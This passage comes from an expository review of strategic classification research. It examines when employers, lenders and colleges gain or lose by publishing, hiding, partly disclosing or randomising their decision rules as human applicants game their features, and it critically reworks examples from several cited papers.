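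But the secret outcome that they compare with publication isn't an equilibrium. At costs of 0.3 and 0.5, the employer in that outcome hires everyone who has the degree and 87.5 per cent of those who have only the hidden feature. A low type without the degree therefore has a 17.5 per cent chance of the job, which is worth 0.175. A low type who took the degree would be sure of the job and would keep 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Low types would all want the degree, though the outcome requires that none of them take it. The error comes from a reversed inequality in the appendix. Low types stay away only if

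C_L ≥ R − (R − C_H)(1 − λ)/λ,

which is 0.825 here, and C2 contains no costs that high.

At least two other outcomes are equilibria at these costs. In one, all the high types and 69 per cent of the low types take the degree, as in C3. Publishing then lowers the employer's earnings from 41.25 to 35 and raises applicants' surplus from 28.75 to 60.

In the other, about 76 per cent of high types and 52 per cent of low types take the degree, and the employer earns 31.4. Here publication does help both sides, since applicants' surplus also rises, from 38.3 to 60. For both types to be undecided, low types only need to gain more from the degree than high types do, which is possible because low types are less likely to have the hidden feature. Wang and colleagues wrongly rule out such outcomes because they say the employer would have to hire low types more often than high types.

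This outcome looks fragile, though. If slightly more high types took the degree, the employer would hire more people with degrees and fewer without, which would give other high types a reason to take it too. (Similar outcomes exist in parts of N3 and C3, and publication would also bring the employer a small gain there instead of a loss.) The case that publication benefits both sides is therefore much weaker than the paper suggests, and it depends on an outcome that the paper's own analysis excludes.

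### Commitment and a flexible wage

The thesis version lets the transparent employer commit to its hiring rule. With costs of 0.5 and 0.9, which fall in C1, the employer can announce that it will hire only 90 per cent of applicants with degrees, chosen at random. A low type then expects to earn 0.9 from a degree that costs 0.9, so it has no reason to get one. The employer hires 45 high types and earns 49.5, compared with 35 without commitment and 10 under secrecy. But it must turn away 5 high types who would each bring a profit of 1.1, so it will be tempted to hire them anyway.

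Wang shows that a transparent employer with this power always earns more than a secret one in C1, even when the degree adds little. At β = 0.3, where publication alone lowered profit from 10 to 5, the employer earns 36 by committing to a rule. Applicants get a surplus of 20 instead of 30. The employer's gains come from both disclosure and moving first.

Another extension lets the employer cut the wage. Under secrecy, high types take the degree only if 0.2 of the wage covers its cost, C_H, so the wage must be at least five times C_H. After publication, the wage only has to exceed C_H. The employer can therefore cut the wage further without losing the high types' effort, and Wang finds that publication remains at least as profitable as secrecy where it was already the better choice. The analysis leaves out wage increases, which an employer might use under secrecy to get high types to invest.

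Applicants may also be wrong about how well the hidden feature predicts talent. If they overrate it, high types rely on it even more and skip the degree even when it costs less, so publishing the features helps the employer in more cases. If they underrate it, publishing helps in fewer cases, but still in some.

### If the hidden feature leaks

The model requires that applicants not know the hidden feature until the employer reveals it. In one reading, applicants try to acquire it by changing many features at once, and high types succeed more often, but applicants never learn whether they succeeded.

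Suppose instead that a share g of the applicants who lack the feature find out what it is and copy it. In N1, where nobody takes the degree at any wage the employer pays, its profit becomes

10 − 35g.

If the secret leaked to 29 per cent of these applicants, the employer would no longer benefit from keeping it, so publication would do no harm even in the region where it looked most harmful.

In C4, the same leak could help the employer. Once so many applicants copy the feature that it no longer justifies hiring people without degrees, high types have to get the degree, just as they would after publication. The leak may therefore already have given the employer most of the benefit of publishing.

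### If some applicants don't copy it

Wang and colleagues assume that copying the feature takes almost no effort and that everyone does it. They regard this as the hardest test for disclosure, because the feature loses all its predictive power. Many features aren't so easy to change. Cofone and Strandburg (2019) say in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* that blanket claims about disclosure leading to gaming are overblown.

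In the thesis, Wang assumes that copying the feature is expensive and finds that the transparent employer earns at least as much as before. For example, if copying the feature costs more than the wage, nobody copies it. When both types can afford the degree, the employer can then hire only applicants who have both the degree and the feature, and earn 40 instead of 35.

In C4, though, high types took the degree because everyone copied the feature. Suppose instead that the employer publishes the feature and copying it is too hard for anyone. The 40 high types who have the feature now know they have it, so they can skip the degree if the employer is willing to hire on the feature alone. Only the 10 high types without the feature need the degree. The employer hires those 10, the other 40 high types and the 10 low types who have the feature, and earns 11 + 20 − 10 = 21.

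This payoff of 21 is well below the 55 the employer earns when everyone copies. The thesis also gives 55 for expensive copying, because it considers a different equilibrium, in which the employer rejects everyone without a degree. Applicants would do better in the equilibrium where the employer earns 21, and in the main model Wang and colleagues select the secret outcome that is best for applicants. If they did the same here, expensive copying would make publication less profitable in C4, though still more profitable than secrecy. Assuming that everyone copies therefore counts against publication in N1 and N3, where the employer needs the feature's information, but favours it in C4, where the feature is a hindrance.

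### Which secret outcome the employer starts from

At some costs, there is more than one equilibrium under secrecy. In one equilibrium of C4, the high types all skip the degree because the employer hires on the hidden feature, and the employer earns 10. In the other, they all take it because the employer hires only people with degrees, and the employer earns 55. C1 also has two equilibria, one in which nobody takes the degree and the employer earns 10, and one like C3 in which the employer earns 41.25.

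Wang and colleagues select the outcome that gives both types of applicant the highest payoff. In C1 and C4, this is the outcome in which nobody takes the degree, which is also the worst for the employer. Their choice strongly favours disclosure. If the comparison started instead from the outcome under secrecy that is best for the employer, publishing the features would leave its profit unchanged in N2 and C4 and lower it in the other five regions.

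| Region | Secret profit, applicants' best outcome | Secret profit, employer's best outcome | Published profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 10 | 41.25 | 35 |
| C4 | 10 | 55 | 55 |

The thesis justifies the choice partly by the order of moves, since applicants act first under secrecy. But this is hard to reconcile with the reason for using Nash outcomes, which was that applicants are too numerous and uncoordinated to act as a leader. If applicants can't jointly influence the employer's rule, they also can't easily agree on the outcome they like best.

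The history of the degree in an occupation may be a better guide to whether disclosure will help. If the degree is new, or few people in the occupation have ever had one, employers will have learned to hire without it, and no applicant has a reason to be the first to pay for it. Disclosure could then move everyone to a more profitable pattern, in which good applicants get degrees and employers expect them. If that pattern already exists, disclosure can't produce this gain.

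An employer can check its hiring records to see which pattern it is in, and Wang suggests that managers use such data to work out which region applies to them. But if nobody in the records has the degree, the records look the same in N1, C1 and C4. In the example, publishing would then change the profit on 100 applicants by −10, +25 or +45, depending on what a degree would cost people who have never taken one.

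## When applicants guess at a hidden rule

In the hiring model, applicants do nothing about a feature the employer keeps secret. Borrowers, however, may guess at a lender's secret rule from what happened to friends who applied for loans. They then still game the rule, though secrecy changes how they do it.

### A hidden bar

Suppose a bank has the same applicants as the college that raised its bar. Their true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, those with 50 or more are qualified, and anyone can add up to 10 points to their score. The bank also sets its bar at 60 but keeps it secret.

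If applicants believe the bar is 55, those with true scores from 45 to 55 raise their scores to exactly 55, and those above 55 see no need to raise theirs. The bank then rejects everyone with a true score below 60, including the qualified applicants from 50 to 60, so it misclassifies 10 per cent of applicants. If applicants believe the bar is 65, those with true scores from 55 to 65 raise their scores to 65 and are accepted. Those from 50 to 55 think the bar is out of reach and leave their scores unchanged, so the bank wrongly rejects them and misclassifies 5 per cent of applicants.

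Guesses that are slightly too low cause many more errors than guesses that are slightly too high. If applicants believe the cutoff is 61, the bank misclassifies 1 per cent of them. If they believe it is 59, the bank misclassifies the full 10 per cent, because everyone who needs to raise their score stops a point short. So it isn't enough for guesses to be right on average. If they are spread evenly between 55 and 65, the bank misclassifies 6.25 per cent of applicants. Cautious applicants would probably aim a few points above their guess, which would reduce the errors.

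The bank could instead hide a bar of 50. The table shows the error for each hidden bar.

| What applicants believe | Error with a hidden bar of 50 | Error with a hidden bar of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so they don't react | 0% | 10% |
| The bar is 45 | 0% | 10% |
| The bar is 50 | 10% | 10% |
| The bar is 55 | 5% | 10% |
| The bar is 60 | 0% | 0% |
| The bar is 65 | 0% | 5% |

With a bar of 50, anyone who gets in only by climbing is unqualified, so wrong guesses can only reduce the bank's errors. Wrong guesses can only add errors if the bar is 60, because everyone who climbs over that bar is qualified. A bank that plans to keep its bar secret therefore shouldn't use the one it would have published. In this example, though, the bank can't gain from secrecy, because publishing the bar of 60 already gives perfect accuracy.

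### The price of opacity

Ghalme and colleagues study a bank that hides a rule designed for informed applicants, like the hidden bar of 60. Let f be the bank's rule, f̂ the applicants' estimate of it, and h(x) the correct decision for an applicant with true features x. Let Δ_f̂(x) be the features that this applicant presents when responding to f̂. The bank's error is

err(f, f̂) = P[ f(Δ_f̂(x)) ≠ h(x) ],

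and the price of opacity is err(f, f̂) − err(f, f). With the bar at 60, the price is 10 percentage points if applicants believe the bar is 55 and 5 points if they believe it is 65.

Two sets of applicants help explain why a good guess can still do a lot of harm. The disagreement set S contains everyone whom f and f̂ would classify differently if nobody changed their features. The enlargement set E contains everyone whose final outcome depends on whether they respond to f or to f̂. If applicants believe the bar is 59 when it is 60, S is only the 1 per cent of them with true scores between 59 and 60, but E is the 10 per cent between 50 and 60. Applicants who change their features to pass move exactly to where they think the bar is, so many of them can land in the narrow range where their guess is wrong.

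Everyone in E would be accepted if the rule were public but is rejected when it is hidden. An applicant who can get accepted will do so if they know the rule, but may fail if they guess it wrong. An applicant who couldn't get accepted even knowing the rule won't get accepted by guessing. Hiding a given rule can therefore only turn acceptances into rejections.

Some of these rejections are mistakes and others are corrections. Let E⁺ be the qualified applicants in E and E⁻ the unqualified ones. The price of opacity is then

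P(E⁺) − P(E⁻) = P(E) − 2P(E⁻).

The public rule wrongly accepts everyone in E⁻, so P(E⁻) can't exceed err(f, f). That error has two parts: err(f\*, f\*), which is the error of the best possible public rule f\*, and ε₁, the extra error because the bank learned its rule from limited data. The price is therefore certain to be positive if

P(E) > 2err(f\*, f\*) + 2ε₁.

In the bank's case the right-hand side is zero, so hiding the bar of 60 makes the bank less accurate whenever a wrong guess changes anyone's outcome. If the best public rule misclassified 10 per cent of applicants, the condition would guarantee that hiding the rule reduces accuracy only if E held more than 20 per cent of applicants.

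The price of opacity can also be negative, meaning that hiding the rule reduces error. In an earlier example, half of the applicants could add 20 points and the other half none, and a published bar of 60 misclassified 10 per cent. Suppose the bank hides that bar and applicants believe it is 65. Unqualified gamers with true scores between 40 and 45 now think they can't reach it and don't try, so the bank's error falls to 7.5 per cent. Ghalme and colleagues also simulated a population with scores drawn from two overlapping bell curves, and found that the price of opacity was negative no matter how many examples applicants had to learn from.

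Their bank chooses its hidden rule as if applicants were fully informed, so a positive price doesn't prove that the best public rule beats the best hidden one. Cofone and Strandburg cite the result as evidence that transparency can improve accuracy. The result supports that claim for rules built to withstand gaming, but not for all rules.

### Simulated guesses about loans

In a synthetic test, Ghalme and colleagues drew 5,000 applicants' scores from a bell curve. Those above the mean were qualified, and any applicant could raise their score by up to two standard deviations. Each applicant estimated the rule from a sample of other people's scores and outcomes. With very few examples, secrecy added about 50 percentage points to the bank's error, a price of opacity of about 0.5. This fell to about 0.3 with 100 examples and then hardly changed, even though applicants' estimates were nearly perfect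 after 30.

The hidden-bar example suggests why. About 48 per cent of these applicants have scores between the mean and two standard deviations above it, so they are qualified but must raise their scores to be accepted. If they guess the bar even slightly too low, nearly all of them fall short, and more data shrinks the shortfall without removing it. The price of opacity can be at most 0.5 here, because hiding the rule adds errors only by rejecting qualified people, who are half of the population. Ghalme and colleagues' claim that it can come arbitrarily close to 1 in this setting must therefore be wrong.

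They also used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American peer-to-peer lending site. The rule relied on six features, including available credit, card utilisation and length of credit history. When nobody changed their features, an ordinary linear classifier classified about 84 per cent of requests correctly. The robust method of Hardt and colleagues was nearly as accurate when simulated borrowers knew the rule. When borrowers had to guess the rule from a few examples, the method's accuracy was about 9 percentage points lower, no better than if they hadn't reacted. It was still about 4 points lower when each borrower had 4,096 examples, far more than any real borrower could collect from friends. Most borrowers who had seen 1,024 examples changed their features in the right direction, but many didn't change them enough to cross the decision boundary.

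The borrowers' details were real, but their responses were computed on the assumption that nobody aimed above the estimated boundary for safety. A borrower counted as "qualified" if Prosper's own risk grade was B or better, whether or not they repaid. The 4 to 9 points therefore measure how well the rule reproduced Prosper's grades under an assumed kind of gaming, and an actual lender's losses from defaults could be quite different.

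Prosper's data also recorded friendships, so Ghalme and colleagues could work out what borrowers would have guessed from their friends' results. One woman's true features were good enough for a loan, but nearly all of her contacts had been refused. She would have guessed the rule wrong, changed her features and been turned down. A qualified applicant in the hidden-bar example could fail only by climbing too little, but when there are several features, they can also fail by changing the wrong ones.

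### The price of transparency

Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2016), in *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning*, define a measure that seems to be the opposite of the price of opacity:

price of transparency = cost to the decision maker with a public rule / cost with a secret rule.

They assume that people report their features truthfully if the rule is secret, so the ratio can't fall below 1 and the model can't show a gain from publication.

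In their model, people want to look somewhat better than they are. For example, a professor may write a recommendation letter that flatters a student, but not so much that the professor loses credibility. The decision maker knows how much people exaggerate on average and corrects for it, then sorts them into a fixed number of classes. It still loses accuracy because some people exaggerate more than others. If there are two classes, and the desired exaggeration varies as much as true quality but is unrelated to it, their formula implies that publication would raise the decision maker's average squared error by about 48 per cent.

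The two prices compare a public rule with different kinds of secrecy. Akyol and colleagues' figure applies to a feature that nobody would think to change, while the price of opacity is more relevant to credit scores, which many people try to improve.

### Guessing from last year's rule

Shao and colleagues, who gave the example of colleges that publish past cut-offs, model a decision maker who is still learning the right rule and can revise its current rule after each mistake. Applicants arrive one at a time. If they can't see the current rule, they respond to a weighted average of past ones, where the latest has weight 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on.

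The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how long applicants remember past rules. When γ is near 0, they respond only to the latest rule, and when it is near 1, they weight all past rules almost equally. The weights add up to about 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of past rules that still influence applicants. That number is 2 when γ is 0.5 and 10 when γ is 0.9.

For example, suppose a college has long accepted certificate A in every subject, then learns from a mistake that it should have asked for certificate B in one of them. Applicants have time for only one certificate. If the college publishes the change, qualified applicants take B and it makes no further mistakes. If it hides the change, they keep taking A until B has more weight in their average. This takes 7 rounds when γ is 0.9 and 69 when γ is 0.99. If each of those rounds brings a qualified applicant in that subject, the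 college wrongly rejects all of them. Shao and colleagues use a more general version of this case to prove that secrecy can multiply mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ).

The other factor, k_in, is the largest number of different true profiles that can look the same. If scores are whole numbers and applicants can add up to 10 points, a score of 60 could come from any true score from 50 to 60, so k_in is 11. The size of k_in matters because the decision maker learns from its mistakes. When it rejects someone who turns out to be qualified, it needs to know that person's true features.

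The table gives the worst-case number of mistakes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The largest number of profiles one applicant can present is k_out. The Littlestone dimension, d, measures how hard the rule is to learn when applicants don't game it.

| What applicants can see | What they do if they can't get in | Mistakes, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| The current rule | Leave their features alone | k_out × d |
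| The current rule | Possibly change them anyway | k_in × k_out × d |
| Past rules only | Possibly change them anyway | Up to k_in × k_out × d / (1 − γ) |

The factor k_in comes from how applicants break ties. An applicant who can't get in whatever they do has no reason to prefer one set of features over another. The usual assumption is that they change nothing, so the decision maker sees their true features. If they may change something anyway, k_in appears even when the rule is public. Still, secrecy makes pointless changes more likely, because people who misjudge a rule will see advantages that don't exist. The factor 1/(1 − γ) doesn't depend on ties, so it is more clearly a harm caused by secrecy.

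These figures are for a worst case in which an adversary picks the order of applicants and settles every tie in the most harmful way. Shao and colleagues prove that each factor is unavoidable in some cases, but not that a decision maker could face both in full at once. They also consider only decision makers that don't randomise. A college that used the right rule from the start would make no mistakes even if it kept the rule secret, because the average of past rules would be that same rule. The harm therefore comes from changing a hidden rule, and the bounds give little indication of what an ordinary college would lose.

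A decision maker that hides its rule can limit the damage by revising it less often. In one algorithm, it waits for a number of mistakes before each revision (12 if γ is 0.9) so that applicants' beliefs can catch up. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) shows that hiding can also hurt a decision maker that picks its rule at random. If applicants know only the probability of each rule, the decision maker's extra mistakes can keep growing in proportion to the number of applicants. It can avoid this by letting applicants see which rule it has drawn before they act.

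### Groups with different information

People in different social circles may also form different beliefs about the same rule. *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2021) studies a decision maker who wants applicants to improve, when each group learns about the hidden rule only from its own members' results. If everyone in a group has the same value for some feature, the group can't tell whether that feature counts, and in the model its members don't try to change it.

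In one of the paper's examples, quality depends on three features with weights of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. One group can learn about features 1 and 3, and the other about features 2 and 3. If the bank scores applicants by the true weights, the groups' combined improvement is 1.11. The bank can raise this to 1.15 by weighting all three features equally. This gives more weight to feature 3, which matters least to quality but is the only one both groups can learn about. If the bank published the true weights, both groups would work on all three features, and the combined improvement would be 2.

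A hidden rule can even make one group worse. In another example, only feature 2 matters for quality. One group finds it easier to raise feature 2 if it lowers feature 1, so the bank penalises feature 1. In the other group the two features rise and fall together, and its members can learn only that feature 1 counts against them. They lower it, and feature 2 falls as well. Publishing the rule that maximises total improvement would reduce this loss but not eliminate it. The loss comes partly from the difference in how easily the groups can change their features, and Bechavod and colleagues prove that unequal information alone can't make either group worse.

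Two groups guessing at a hidden rule can still improve by different amounts. If changing their features is equally hard for both groups, the gap in improvement is at most the distance between what each can learn about the true weights. This limit is a poor guide to the actual gap. Bechavod and colleagues ran simulations with Taiwanese credit data, splitting people by age and then by education. The limit was about 0.5 for both splits, but the gap was 0.34 between the age groups and only 0.05 between the education groups. They assumed that people learn from others in their own group, since the data didn't record who knew whom.

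They also prove that no group gets worse if everyone knows the rule and the bank uses the most accurate weights. They suggest from this that even a mostly self-interested bank could gain by being more transparent. That follows only if the bank benefits from better applicants, as a lender usually would, and not if it cares only about predicting repayment.

How people treat their own uncertainty matters too. Avasarala, Wang and Ziani (2025), in *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning*, compare people who take a noisy estimate of the rule at face value with people who weigh it against what they already believed. Suppose a feature has weight θ, the estimate has a variance of σ², and changing the feature by z costs az²/2. Those who take the estimate at face value gain

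(θ² − σ²)/(2a)

on average. If the noise is larger than the weight, they would have done better to do nothing. People with low costs lose most, because they make the largest changes in response to wrong information. People who allow for the noise avoid such large losses.

### What the bank has to know

Secrecy can beat the best published rule only if that rule makes some mistakes. Suppose half of the bank's applicants can add 5 points to their scores and the other half can add 15. The lowest error rate the bank can achieve with a published bar is then 5 per cent, at any bar from 55 to 65. A hidden bar of 50 has an error rate of zero if nobody reacts to it, and 10 per cent if everybody guesses it correctly.

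If all applicants make the same guess, secrecy is worse for the bank than publishing when the guess is between 50 and 55, and better when it is below 50 or above 55. If some applicants know the exact bar and the rest don't react, secrecy is better as long as fewer than half know it. Knowing that applicants are uncertain therefore isn't enough to decide whether to publish. The bank also has to know how many of them respond to the secret rule and what they guess.

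The firm also has to know which applicants make the mistakes. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, study people who misjudge how much each feature counts. Such people are worse at gaming, which helps the firm if their mistakes mainly keep out unqualified applicants but hurts it if they mainly keep out qualified ones. The firm can lose even if it knows how people misjudge the weights and chooses its rule accordingly.

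A bank that hides its rule still benefits from knowing what applicants guess. Suppose everyone can again add 10 points and guesses are spread evenly between 55 and 65. A bank that knows this can lower its hidden bar from 60 to 50 and cut its error from 6.25 to 1.25 per cent, provided that the guesses don't change. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) similarly finds that a decision maker should set a less strict threshold when applicants respond imperfectly. Ghalme and colleagues show that a bank could learn a nearly optimal hidden rule if it knew what applicants would believe under every rule it might choose. But the bank would have to find this out, whereas a bank that publishes its rule has a much better idea of what applicants are responding to.

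Even then, applicants may not understand what they have read. Ebrahimi and colleagues asked 100 people to advise a relative on how to divide 10 hours among the parts of a college application. Everyone saw a chart with the exact weights an AI system would use. When all parts had equal weight, 35 of 52 people found a best answer, but only 6 of 48 did when the weights differed. People given unequal weights tended to assign too little time to the part that counted most. Publication might therefore bring less accuracy than models with perfectly informed applicants predict, especially when a rule has many unequal weights.

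Finally, the bank has to know how long wrong beliefs will last. *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang, 2023) considers people who never see the current rule but make calibrated forecasts of it, meaning that whenever they forecast a certain rule, the rules used on those occasions average out to that forecast. Against such people, the decision maker can learn to get the same long-run average payoff as it would by publicly committing to its best rule, but no more. In Frankel and Kartik's lending example, a lender that kept its weight secret from such borrowers could not get its average loss below 0.289, the loss under the best published weight.

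## Publishing part of the rule

A decision maker can also publish only part of its rule. A lender might say that it ignores collateral, an employer that its interview will cover lists and binary trees, or a college that its cut-off will fall within a certain range. Such statements narrow down the possible rules without telling applicants which one applies. The remaining doubt can deter bad applicants more than good ones. This depends on how applicants deal with doubt, and the main studies make different assumptions about that.

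### Three possible cut-offs

Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, assume that applicants weigh the odds. All applicants start with the same beliefs about which rules are likely. The decision maker has already fixed its rule and announces a set of possible rules, which must include the real one. Applicants then discard every rule outside the set and scale up the probabilities of the rest. If they gave rule h a probability of π(h) before the announcement, and the whole set H a probability of π(H), they now give rule h a probability of

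π(h) / π(H).

Each applicant then makes whatever change gives the best chance of acceptance for its cost.

In one of their examples, with the numbers scaled up, a college has two applicants. The qualified one scores 40 and the unqualified one scores 0. A place is worth 100 to each of them, and each extra point costs 1. The college's bar is 50, but before any announcement both applicants think there is a 20 per cent chance that it is 10, a 10 per cent chance that it is 50 and a 70 per cent chance that it is 70.

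| What the college announces | Unqualified applicant | Qualified applicant | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Climbs to 70 and gets in | Climbs to 70 and gets in | 1 of 2 |
| The bar is 50 | Climbs to 50 and gets in | Climbs to 50 and gets in | 1 of 2 |
| The bar is 10 or 50 | Climbs to 10 and fails | Climbs to 50 and gets in | 2 of 2 |

After the partial announcement, both applicants think there is a two-thirds chance that the bar is 10. The unqualified applicant can spend 10 on a two-thirds chance of a place, for an expected gain of about 57, or spend 50 on a certain place, for a gain of 50. This applicant takes the gamble because its expected gain is higher, but it fails. The qualified applicant already clears 10, so it is worth spending another 10 to remove the one-third risk of rejection.

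The college could do equally well by publishing a bar of 120, if its scores went that high. The unqualified applicant would have to spend 120 on a place worth 100, while the qualified one would need only 80. Partial disclosure helps in this example because none of the three possible bars is high enough to keep the unqualified applicant out. The qualified applicant also spends only 10 under partial disclosure, instead of 80.

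The college's success also depends on applicants taking the announcement at face value. If they suspected that the college had named the bar of 10 as a decoy, they would think 50 more likely. The announcement has already raised the probability of 50 to 33 per cent, and the unqualified applicant climbs to 50 once that probability exceeds 40 per cent.

### A range of cut-offs

Cohen and colleagues also study applicants who think that every cut-off in a range is equally likely. In the earlier college example, applicants have true scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 and need 50 to be qualified. A place is worth as much to them as the effort of adding 10 points.

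If the college announces a range less than 10 points wide, such as 52 to 60, each point an applicant climbs within it leaves them better off, so everyone with a true score from 50 to 60 climbs to 60, as they would if the college published a bar of 60. If the range is more than 10 points wide, climbing is never worthwhile, and everyone keeps their true score. A college that announces a range of 44 to 56 and uses a hidden bar of 50 therefore makes no mistakes, and its applicants spend nothing on gaming.

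A truthful announcement can only narrow what applicants believe, though. If applicants already know that a college's bar is always close to 50, the college can't make them less certain by announcing a wide range.

The best amount of disclosure also depends on which mistakes the decision maker most wants to avoid. Cohen and colleagues prove that when the cut-off is at or above the true standard, full publication leads to the fewest wrong rejections. Announcing nothing never leads to more wrong acceptances than full publication, and a partial announcement sometimes leads to fewer than either. A lender that loses a whole loan with every default therefore has more reason to withhold some or all of the rule than a benefits agency that worries mainly about turning away eligible people.

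### Applicants who want to be certain

Hikri and Rosenfeld assume that applicants prepare for the worst. Given a set Γ of possible rules, an applicant with features x chooses new features x′ to maximise

(the worst result that any rule in Γ would give x′) − α × (the cost of moving from x to x′),

where α determines how much the cost matters. Applicants therefore change their features only if every rule in the set would then accept them and the change is worth its cost.

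An employer might announce that its coding interview will test either problem solving or knowledge of algorithms, but not both. A candidate who is good at only one has to learn the other to be sure of passing, while someone who is good at both doesn't need to prepare. If learning takes enough effort, the announcement keeps weak candidates from preparing, even though the interview tests only one subject.

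With two features, a linear rule divides applicants by a straight line. When the decision maker announces several such rules, the area they all accept can have corners. The decision maker still uses one straight line, but the other rules affect who tries to cross it. Hikri and Rosenfeld show that this can make decisions more accurate than any straight line would be without gaming.

They tested the idea on artificial data with two features.

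| How they trained the rule | Rules announced | Accuracy after applicants respond |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring gaming | 1 | 62.9% |
| Allowing for gaming, with full publication | 1 | 88.4% |
| Allowing for gaming, with a partial announcement | 2 | 94.5% |
| Allowing for gaming, with a partial announcement | 3 | 99.2% |

In the last row, the decision maker uses the same naive rule as in the first. The whole gain of 36 percentage points comes from announcing two other rules alongside it, which stop unqualified applicants from moving while leaving qualified ones a way to be accepted. But Hikri and Rosenfeld labelled the data to match the pattern that three such rules can produce, and removed the cases near the boundary. The 99.2 per cent figure therefore reflects ideal conditions, and real applicants are unlikely to fit the pattern so neatly.

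In a second test, they drew qualified and unqualified applicants from overlapping bell curves, with two to five features. Accuracy generally rose as they allowed more rules, up to seven. This test also favoured the method, because they had spread the unqualified applicants widely to increase the effect of ambiguity.

### Ranges of weights in census data

Hikri and Rosenfeld then used census records from Alabama to predict whether people had jobs. The decision maker announced a range for each feature's weight instead of a list of rules. When the ranges had to be very narrow, their method was no better than a rule trained for full publication. As the limits on width were loosened, its accuracy rose and then levelled off, and the method began choosing ranges narrower than the limits allowed.

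They compared this with a decision maker that trained its rule for full publication and only afterwards put the widest permitted ranges around its weights. Its accuracy soon fell to 50 per cent, no better than guessing on these data. Its rule, like the hidden bar of 60, depended on good applicants making an effort that they no longer knew enough to make.

The test used real records but simulated the responses. The seven features included age, marital status and citizenship, and the simulated people could change all of them at a cost. The test is therefore better evidence about the training method than about what jobseekers would do.

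### What vagueness costs applicants

For cautious applicants, adding a rule to an announced set never makes it easier to be sure of acceptance, because they have to satisfy one more rule. Some will also make changes that the real rule doesn't require. But a decision maker that may announce more rules can also choose a different real rule, which may reduce the total burden on qualified applicants. In the artificial data, three rules placed a much smaller burden on them than the single robust rule did. In the bell-curve test, the burden first fell as the number of rules grew and then rose moderately.

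A law that only required the published set of possible rules to include the real one would achieve little, because a decision maker could publish its real rule together with the exact opposite, and no applicant could satisfy both. Hikri and Rosenfeld therefore include a regulator that limits the size of the set or requires the other rules to resemble the real one.

### Caution or calculation

Hiding only the cut-off has a limited effect on cautious applicants, because they act as if it were the highest value in the possible range. Hikri and Rosenfeld prove that hiding it from them is equivalent to making gaming harder under an ordinary published rule. This can reduce gaming, but it can't raise accuracy above what the best rule would achieve if nobody gamed.

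The table shows the college's errors with a hidden bar of 50, depending on how applicants respond to the announced range.

| Applicants | Announced range of 44 to 56 | Announced range of 45 to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Think every bar in the range equally likely | 0% | 0% |
| Prepare for the highest bar | 4% | 0% |
| Have found out that the bar is 50 | 10% | 10% |

With the range of 44 to 56, cautious applicants with true scores from 46 to 56 raise their scores to 56, and the college wrongly accepts those whose true scores are below 50. Extending the range to 60 prevents this, but qualified applicants with true scores between 50 and 60 then raise their scores unnecessarily.

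Partial disclosure also loses its benefit in the example with three bars if applicants are cautious. A cautious unqualified applicant who is told that the bar is 10 or 50 spends 50 to be certain of a place worth 100, and gets in.

Applicants who weigh the odds can in turn undermine a set designed for cautious ones. Suppose a job is worth 10 units of effort to a candidate, and the interview will cover one of two subjects, which take 4 and 8 units to learn. A cautious candidate gives up, because learning both would take 12. A candidate who thinks the two subjects equally likely learns the easier one, since an even chance of the job is worth 5, and gets the job half the time.

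Hikri and Rosenfeld say that their assumption suits people who would rather give something up for certainty than rely on favourable odds. The assumption is probably more realistic for someone with a single chance at a licence than for someone applying to 20 employers. Their experiments can't show whether real applicants are this cautious, because Hikri and Rosenfeld programmed the applicants to be cautious.

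### A published lottery

A decision maker can also publish everything, including the fact that it will decide some cases by chance. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example in which half of the applicants score 1 and are unqualified, and the other half score 2, the highest possible score, and are qualified. Moving from 1 to 2 costs an applicant half of what acceptance is worth. If the decision maker accepts only people who score 2, the unqualified applicants will all move up to 2, and half of its decisions will be wrong. If it also accepts a random half of those who score 1, moving up gains them no more than it costs, so nobody moves and 75 per cent of decisions are correct.

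Lotteries can also help when some applicants are better at gaming than others. In an earlier example, half of the college's applicants could add 20 points and the rest none, and every published bar from 50 to 70 misclassified 10 per cent of applicants. Suppose the college instead rejects everyone below 40, accepts everyone above 60, and raises the chance of acceptance by 5 percentage points for each point in between. If the effort of adding each point offsets a twentieth of the value of a place, the gamers have no reason to raise their scores. The college then wrongly accepts 2.5 per cent of applicants and wrongly rejects another 2.5 per cent, halving its total errors.

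If everyone can add 10 points, a published bar of 60 is perfectly accurate. A lottery can't improve on that, but it can spare applicants the effort. If the chance of acceptance rises steadily from zero at 45 to certainty at 55, nobody raises their score and the college misclassifies 2.5 per cent. Braverman and Garg measure efficiency as accuracy minus the effort that qualified people spend, on a scale where acceptance is worth 1. The lottery scores 0.975 and the bar of 60 scores 0.95. They prove that, under fairly general assumptions about effort, at least one of the most efficient rules gives nobody a reason to change their score. But the college doesn't bear the applicants' effort, so it would still prefer the bar.

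The college would also be tempted to cancel the lottery. Once applicants have decided not to manipulate their scores, the college would do best to accept exactly those with 50 or more. Braverman and Garg prove that in their model, any lottery more accurate than the best fixed rule creates this temptation. The law may also require a decision maker to treat identical applicants identically. And when applicants can enter several colleges' lotteries, their overall chance of a place depends on how many colleges take part, so the colleges would have to coordinate their odds.

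They suggest making the features noisier instead, for example by restricting what the decision maker can see. In some of their examples, a fixed rule is more accurate with noisy features than with exact ones, because the noise makes gaming less worthwhile. A decision maker may find it easier to do without information than to ignore information it has, which was also the reason for hiding features behind an intermediary.

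### Lotteries between whole rules

*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) extends the idea to rules with many features. The decision maker publishes two rules and draws one at random for each applicant. The best lottery is never worse than the best single rule, because the decision maker can give one rule a probability of 100 per cent.

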